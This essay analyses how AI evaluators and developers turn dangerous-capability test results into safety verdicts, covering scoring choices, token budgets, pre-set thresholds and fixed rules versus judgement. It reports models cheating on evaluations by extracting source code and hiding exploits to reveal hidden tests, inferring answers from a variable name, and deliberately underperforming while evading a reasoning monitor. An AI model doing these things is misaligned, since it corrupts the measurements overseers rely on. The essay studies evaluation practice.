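The way evaluators score unusual runs can matter more than sampling error. In an extreme case in June 2026, METR got two very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol depending on how it scored the model's cheating, and it also calculated a third. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, and detected more of it in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model extracted source code and hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

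| How METR treats runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range that the tasks can measure |

Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so it was not a neutral compromise. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. A developer with a threshold set at a 40-hour horizon would have cleared the model under the standard method but not under the other two.

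METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models at software and research tasks, that it would not enable fully automated AI research, and that it did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based these conclusions on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

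That judgement seems reasonable, but it rests on weaker evidence than a measured horizon would have provided. The benchmark scores came from OpenAI, and a trend is a poor guide to a model that departs from it. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it cautions readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

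### Limits on computing power per attempt

Evaluators also decide when to stop an attempt, usually by capping the number of tokens. A model that runs out of tokens gets the same zero as a model that could never have finished.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular published in March 2026, found that evaluators need large token budgets to measure the cyber abilities of recent models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* then varied the budget across several kinds of task. In its suite of short cyber challenges, about 8 per cent of the tasks took models at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25 per cent.

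The token cap also affects the estimated time horizon. AISI estimated that the leading models have an 80 per cent success rate on cyber tasks about 2 hours long with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours long with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the time horizon rose about 60 per cent more steeply with the larger cap, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. A developer who kept the same cap would therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last.

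Token caps affect the longest tasks most. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber challenges, AISI found that the fewest tokens any model needed to complete a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. Tasks that take a person a minute needed thousands of tokens, hour-long tasks needed millions, and week-long tasks needed billions. No model completed "The Last Ones", AISI's 20-hour network attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

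Token caps are a particular problem for all-must-pass rules. Evaluators tend to pick bottleneck steps because they take attackers the most time, so a cap is most likely to cut short the step that is also most likely to lead to a verdict that the model lacks the capability. More attempts under the same cap don't help. If S3 needed 10 million tokens, twenty attempts with 2.5 million each would all fail, and they would show only that the success rate under that cap is probably below 14 per cent. One attempt with the same 50 million tokens in total might succeed.

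A larger token budget does not always help. AISI found that every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. It suspects that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that hit its token limit on about 81 per cent of the Cybench tasks it failed, yet a substantially larger budget barely improved its success rate. Hitting the limit therefore doesn't prove that the limit caused the failure.

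The opposite mistake is to take a flat curve as proof that a model has reached its ceiling. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a plateau may come from a time limit or a cap on the number of turns. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance on its simulated networks had not levelled off at any budget tested.

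Evaluators can deal with this by reporting success as a curve over budgets instead of a single score. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) limits each run by its cost in dollars and works out, from the same runs, how often the model would have succeeded under every lower limit. The agents don't know their budget, which keeps the calculation simple but may understate what they could do if they could plan around it. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each task by checking whether models can solve harder tasks when given more computing power. A failure below that budget would count as inconclusive.

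METR's 2024 protocol set the budget for a task at no less than twice the cost of the human labour it would take, and METR said then that agents rarely made good use of much more. AISI's results have made that observation out of date. They also cast doubt on an exception in the protocol that let evaluators cut short harder tasks if a model was obviously unlikely to succeed, because newer models gain most from a larger budget on those tasks.

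### Why evaluators should fix the numbers in advance

Suppose Model A succeeds once in ten tries at S3. This result is consistent with a true success rate from about 0.005 to 0.39. With a pass mark of 0.50, the evaluator can clear the model. With a mark of 0.05, the result is inconclusive, and the verdict depends on whether the developer has to prove inability or the evaluator has to prove ability. Someone who chooses the mark after seeing the result can therefore plausibly justify either verdict.

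Choosing the number of runs after seeing the results is just as risky. Suppose an evaluator clears a model after 29 failures in a row, which would happen to Model A at S3 only 4.7 per cent of the time. If the evaluator blames a fault in the batch whenever the model succeeds and starts a new one, the chance that at least one of five batches contains only failures rises to 21 per cent.

Under METR's protocol, if the 95 per cent interval for a model's score includes the threshold, evaluators must either run all the tasks again until the interval lies wholly below it or treat the model as having crossed it. They must also correct for early stopping, because each look at the results is another chance for the interval to fall below the threshold by luck. If they planned five looks, a simple correction would divide the 5 per cent error rate equally, allowing 1 per cent at each.

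METR considers the confidence level less important than the other choices. It suggested that a level much higher than 95 per cent may be appropriate for potentially catastrophic capabilities, but expected most of the uncertainty to be about whether the threshold is in the right place. Evaluators can make up for a less strict confidence level by setting a lower threshold. This trade-off is another reason to settle both together, since a developer could otherwise adjust whichever gave the better result.

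The FDA tells drug companies to specify every endpoint and analysis in advance and not to change the plan once they know which patients received the drug. Some AI developers now do something similar. *CT0* (2026), which presents a cybersecurity model, fixed the prompts, thresholds and computing budgets before the test runs. It also does not compare its single-attempt scores with other developers' best-of-several scores, because the gap partly reflects the extra computing power.

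But a fixed plan can become outdated, as METR's token budgets did, and evaluators sometimes discover only during a test that a task is broken. METR worried that developers who rewrite an evaluation after a model crosses a threshold would face intense pressure to get the result they want, and it proposed that independent experts scrutinise any changes.

METR's elicitation guidelines let evaluators rerun or exclude runs with spurious failures at their discretion, but not in ways that reduce the total score. If the score falls significantly after such changes, METR treats this as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation.

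## How developers and evaluators reach the verdict in practice

Setting pass marks in advance does little to determine the verdict unless someone has also decided how to treat a model that passes some tests and fails others. In the assessments OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2026, company staff made that decision mostly by judgement. Google DeepMind also sets a lower mark that triggers a closer look before anyone has to decide.

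### How OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical

OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability contains one clear aggregation rule. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and build working exploits for them without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, starting from only a high-level goal.

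The rule doesn't extend below that level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model's release on 3 September, reports cyber results from six automated benchmarks, two trials that in-house experts supervised and three suites that Irregular ran. OpenAI sets no pass mark for any of them and doesn't call any set of results necessary or sufficient for Critical.

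Each benchmark has its own way of combining results, however, and the differences matter:

| Test | What counts as success | Astra's result |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 known flaws in a browser component | Share of 16 abilities shown over five attempts, with full marks if any attempt runs the attacker's code | 100% |
| ExploitGym, 869 known flaws | Running the attacker's code through the intended flaw, with no partial credit | Above GPT-5.6 Sol |
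| SRE-Bench, 262 programs to reverse-engineer | Meeting all six objectives, best of four attempts | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench, 22 targets | Recovering a protected string | 45.5% |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber, 226 challenges | Solving the challenge | 38% |

On one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, but it recalled an older flaw in the same software, used that instead and got full marks. ExploitGym would have counted the same run as a failure, because its AI judge checks that the model used the intended flaw. Neither treatment quite fits the threshold, since an attacker can use any flaw that works, but recalling an old one is poor evidence that a model can find new ones. OpenAI suspected that such memories had inflated the score, so it built a second version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on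 that version too, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

The expert-supervised trials come closest to testing the threshold. The experts had Astra attack a browser and the core of an operating system, both hardened and widely used. They could supervise for safety but not offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this build lacked some protections in the released version. Astra adapted its attack to the released version in another 12 hours. It went from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system in less than 12 hours.

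Irregular's results suggest a lower rating. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successes involved previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. An evaluator who required both sets of tests to support a Critical rating would have placed Astra below Critical.

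OpenAI counted its own experts' successes despite Irregular's failures. That seems right for a question about ability, because one success shows that the task is possible, while a failure may reflect the tools or time available. The word "many" in the first condition is harder to satisfy, because the expert trials covered two targets and someone had to judge that success there would carry over to many others.

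OpenAI reached its verdict on Astra in two stages. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical capability. That finding was enough for OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra that did not comply with its strengthened safeguards. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the threshold.

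The card attributes the capability verdict only to "we". For the safeguards, it reports that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and the company's leadership determined that the protections were sufficient for release.

### Three passes out of four in biology

OpenAI sets numerical thresholds for its biological and chemical weapons tests, which it calls "indicative thresholds." Four tests bear on the High level, which concerns novices trying to make a known agent. All four test laboratory troubleshooting, which OpenAI believes is one of the main bottlenecks for novices. Astra often refused to answer, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

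| Test | Indicative threshold | Raw score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI decided, as a precaution, to treat the model as High. This looks like a majority rule, but OpenAI doesn't describe it as one. It also doesn't explain what two passes would have meant, which is how many Astra gets on raw scores. A rule requiring the model to pass every test would have cleared Astra, because it failed the test on published protocols.

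OpenAI also believes that two of the three tests Astra passed may be saturated, meaning recent models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. It is considering retiring both. Doing so would leave one pass and one failure, so a majority rule would no longer flag Astra, even though the model had not changed.

The Critical level covers a model that helps an expert develop a dangerous new agent or completes the whole engineering cycle without people. OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction, three of them new.

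| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a viral shell package | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations change a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which bat coronaviruses enter which mammals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How a bacterial virus and its host evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra passed none of the four, so OpenAI did not treat it as Critical. Any of the counting rules would clear a model with that score, so the result doesn't show which rule OpenAI would use. OpenAI doesn't explain in the card what it would do if a model passed only one.

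OpenAI says that setting score thresholds is difficult and that its approach is preliminary. It drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts to set them for the three new tests.

All four tests measure one bottleneck, the design of something new. At a workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists, OpenAI identified others, including creative ideation, laboratory work and automation. A model that can't design anything new can't complete the whole cycle alone, so the failures are good evidence against the half of the definition about acting alone. They are weaker evidence against the half about helping experts, because an expert who can already do the design might need the model's help with another bottleneck.

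The third verdict concerns AI systems that speed up AI research. Astra solved 78 per cent of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, which had taken its researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI reports that this is below its indicative threshold for High. The other four tests cover tasks such as writing efficient code for OpenAI's hardware and training small models. OpenAI discusses Astra's gains on several of these tests but gives no threshold for any of them, so it is unclear whether or how they affected the verdict.

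### Tests that rule a capability in or out

How much evaluators can learn from a pass or a failure depends on the type of test. Nearly every model with the dangerous capability should pass a rule-out test, so failing one is strong evidence that the capability is missing. Almost no model without the capability could pass a rule-in test, so passing one is strong evidence that the capability is there.

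Suppose that, before testing, a model is as likely to have the capability as not. On an easy test, 99 per cent of capable models and 60 per cent of the others pass. On a hard test, 50 per cent of capable models and 1 per cent of the others pass.

| | Chance that the model is capable after a pass | Chance that the model is capable after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 62% | 2.4% |
| Hard test | 98% | 34% |

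Failing the easy test is good evidence that a model lacks the capability, and passing the hard test is good evidence that the model has it. Once every new model passes the easy tests, developers can argue that a model lacks the capability only by citing its failures on hard tests. In this example, a model that fails the hard test still has about a one in three chance of being capable.

An evaluator can also reach a verdict using two thresholds on one subtask. If a success rate of 0.05 or less at S3 ruled the capability out and 0.50 or more ruled it in, the capability would be ruled in for Model B. Model A, at 0.10, would fall between the thresholds, and someone would have to judge.

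### Anthropic's move towards overall judgement

Anthropic's earlier policy put more weight on ruling capabilities in or out. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 covered uplift trials, expert red-teaming, virology tasks and knowledge questions, among other tests. The company could not rule out the level of uplift that its policy called ASL-3, so it released Opus 4 with the matching safeguards, without having to show that the model definitely had the capability.

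This approach works only while some tests can still rule a capability out. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, argues that the benchmarks for ruling out dangerous autonomy were already saturating. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the next major system card, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model Anthropic assessed under this policy, saturated many of the concrete tests, and the conclusion that catastrophic risk remained low involved judgement calls.

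The new policy still has thresholds, including CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, defines CB-2 as functionally replacing the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel weapons. It groups the automated tests by threshold, and the CB-2 group includes a test on packaging viral shells, a task that OpenAI also uses for its Critical level. People also ran tests by hand. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

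Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reaches the same pair of verdicts, largely by comparing the model with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on the chemical and biological tests, and it had not improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic argues that these weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts.

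A disqualifying weakness works like a failed step under an all-must-pass rule. Treating a weakness as disqualifying is sound if it lies in the scarce expertise itself, but much less sound if the user could make up for it, as the actor does for Model B.

Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also hide gradual change. If people examined one model closely, and each of the next five were 10 per cent better than the one before, the developer might judge every difference too small to matter even though the fifth was 61 per cent better than the model people had examined. The developer can prevent this by also comparing each new model with the closely examined one.

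For AI research, Anthropic asks whether a model could substitute for its research scientists and engineers, and whether AI has doubled the pace of development. It concluded that Opus 5.5 was far from substituting for its staff and that internal measures showed no sustained doubling it could attribute to AI. The Mythos 5.1 card draws on evidence including a benchmark, a list of the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers, the trend in general capability and outside testing for its verdict on AI research.

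The thresholds have changed too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists updates to the thresholds for AI research and novel weapons since the previous Risk Report, so "not crossed" verdicts from the spring and from September may refer to different thresholds.

A version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 with its safety training removed scored within the range associated with the company's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation on a simulated influence campaign. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but if a saturated test can't show that a model has crossed a threshold, it can't show that the model hasn't either. The developer would need a better test to support either conclusion.

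Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so Opus 5.5 received no cyber verdict like Astra's. Anthropic still tested the model's cyber abilities and reports that it matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the card. The company sees no indication that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive capabilities.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind deliberately sets some thresholds below the capability level it is worried about. Version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, used alert thresholds to flag models that might be approaching a critical capability level. Flagging a model triggered a response plan, which in most cases centred on mitigations such as protecting the model's weights from theft, training it to refuse harmful requests and filtering misuse.

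Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* adds tracked capability levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, explains that these trigger proportionate assessment and mitigation once a risk becomes significant but before a model reaches a critical level. Stealth and situational awareness, the two abilities in the company's scheming case, now have a tracked level.

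According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google DeepMind's own card, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score reached the alert threshold for cyber, which triggered scrutiny. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, and mitigations stayed in place.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives separate conclusions for four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cybersecurity; machine learning research; and harmful manipulation. It also includes an exploratory approach to misalignment. Averaging the four domains would let a weak result in one dilute a strong result in another, and separate conclusions prevent this.

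An alert helps only if the evaluators attach it to the right score. An alert at a plain mean of 0.60 would flag Model A and miss Model B. An alert at 0.05 on S3 alone would flag both, and people would then have to work out which one was dangerous.

### Fixed rules against expert judgement

The best argument for fixed rules is that outsiders can hold a company to them. When Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies' frameworks, the median overall score was 18 per cent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, and often don't make clear who has the final say. Several measure risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company appearing to lower its own. Stelling's group concludes that the frameworks work better as internal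 tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

They accept that discretion may be practical when the science is uncertain, but they counter the claim that stricter commitments are unrealistic. A company that adopted the best practices already found among the twelve companies would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

A fixed rule can give the wrong verdict when the scores it uses are misleading. The September cards contain several such scores, and in each case people found a problem that the score alone did not reveal. Without the adjustment for refusals, Astra would not have reached the mark on the tacit knowledge test. On a protein binding test that OpenAI has since retired, each question had exactly one right answer among five candidates. OpenAI meant to keep this number secret, but staff reading the transcripts noticed that some early versions of the model had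 inferred it from a variable name containing "single_true". OpenAI also found that the public grading program for the SEC-bench Pro benchmark did not reliably detect whether a model had found the intended flaw.

Outsiders can't easily tell a good judgement from a convenient one. *Parv Mahajan's Shortform* makes this complaint about the July card for Claude Opus 5, which reached the same verdicts as the cards for later models. Opus 5 scored about as well as or better than Mythos 5 on nearly every automated biology benchmark. Anthropic skipped the tests that need many people, such as uplift studies, for lack of time. It still assessed Opus 5 as probably less dangerous than Mythos 5, because Opus 5 was generally a weaker model and an early version had done worse on one long biological task. Mahajan agrees with the conclusion but calls the reasoning deeply flawed.

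In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it makes sense that Opus 5 does not cross a threshold that a similarly capable model did not cross, provided that someone has checked whether its lower price and higher speed change the answer. This check matters because an attacker who pays half as much per attempt can make twice as many attempts on the same budget. Mowshowitz is more critical of the autonomy tests, which he describes as fully saturated, leaving Anthropic to rely on "vibes".

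He also reports the weaknesses that Anthropic cited in Opus 5's biological work. The model checked its own work unproductively and misjudged the scope of tasks, building more than they required. These sound like faults a competent supervisor could correct, so they seem a weak basis for ruling out danger when a skilled person uses the model.

Both writers broadly accept Anthropic's verdicts, which is a point in favour of judgement. But their agreement is little evidence of how well judgement would work on a harder case. When a model is well below a threshold, loose and careful arguments lead to the same verdict. They can lead to different ones when a model is near the threshold, and a company used to loose arguments will have no better method ready.

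Deliberate underperformance is a problem for both approaches. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. A fixed rule would have recorded the lower score. An expert could look for the deception in the model's written reasoning, but when the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, an automated monitor reading that reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert underperformance by Astra. Because people told the model to underperform in these tests, the results don't show that it would do so by itself, but they weaken the claim that careful reading will expose a misleading score.

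Judgement has made verdicts both more and less cautious. OpenAI used it to count refusals as successes and to place Astra at Critical despite Irregular's failures on hardened targets, which delayed the release and restricted access. Anthropic used it to discount a manipulation score that had reached the range for Tier 2. One compromise could be to let experts override a fixed rule freely when that makes the verdict more cautious, but to require outside agreement when it makes the verdict less cautious. OpenAI's decisions would stand, but the manipulation score would still count as reaching the Tier 2 range until Anthropic had a better test or an independent evaluator agreed to set the score aside.

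This would burden developers, because saturated tests flag every new model and they would need outside agreement each time they wanted to retire a saturated test. The burden could be worthwhile if it gave developers a reason to replace tests before they saturate.

### What an outsider needs to check a verdict

OpenAI's biology results include enough numbers for an outsider to check whether Astra's pass on the tacit knowledge test depends on counting refusals as correct. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, a raw score of 63.3 per cent. Counting its 16 refusals as correct raises the total to 54, or 90 per cent. Astra would have needed 10 of those 16 to reach the 80 per cent mark. It got 38 of the other 44 right, or 86 per cent, and at that rate it would have got about 14 of the 16. Astra therefore probably passes even if refusals are not counted as correct, unless the questions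 it refused were much harder than the rest.

The same card gives outsiders reason to doubt some of the thresholds. For the test on unpublished protocols, OpenAI set the threshold at the 80th percentile of expert scores. Only 12 experts took part, so the threshold is close to the third-best score, and one more strong participant could have raised it noticeably.

A report that a model fell short is much less useful if it omits the required score. Astra scored 78 per cent on the 41 research bugs, with a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. Its shortfall would be well within sampling error if High required 80 per cent, but not if it required 95 per cent.

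To check a whole verdict, an outsider needs to know:

- which step of the harmful activity each subtask stands for, and why an attacker could not get around that step;
- how many attempts the model had at each task, and with what budget and tools;
- where each mark came from, and whether the developer set it before seeing the scores;
- the scores before and after any adjustment, including those from tests that the developer has since retired;
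- which different results would have reversed the verdict.

Developers could supply the last item without revealing anything dangerous, and doing so would show their aggregation rule. If OpenAI stated whether one pass in four would make a model Critical in biology, readers would know whether it uses an any-pass rule. OpenAI does well on the fourth item because it published results for the two biology tests it was retiring and explained what was wrong with them.

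Some evidence has to stay secret. OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, along with the configurations and methods, because the flaws may still be unfixed. To judge such results, the public has to rely on an independent reviewer who has seen the evidence.

Outside evaluators often have too little time or too narrow a task to confirm a developer's verdict. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release, with five tasks and 10 business days of access, under an unpaid agreement. It assessed whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic says the findings are consistent with its own determination. But METR states that it did not aim to verify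 compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies, so the findings support the verdict without confirming it. Judging whether AI has doubled the pace of research also depends largely on records that only Anthropic holds.

Internal checks are thin as well. Stelling's group gave seven of the twelve companies a score of zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero, and only Anthropic documented a comparable position in detail. These scores reflect the companies' written frameworks, which may differ from what they do.

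Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing the Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified risk-management criteria. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. Stelling's group notes that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

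California's fine gives companies a reason to keep their aggregation rules vague. A company that wrote "a model that passes three of these four tests is High" could be caught breaking its rule, but one that promised to weigh all the evidence could hardly break that promise. Under the EU Code, a company's framework has to meet outside criteria, so regulators could ask for the rule itself.
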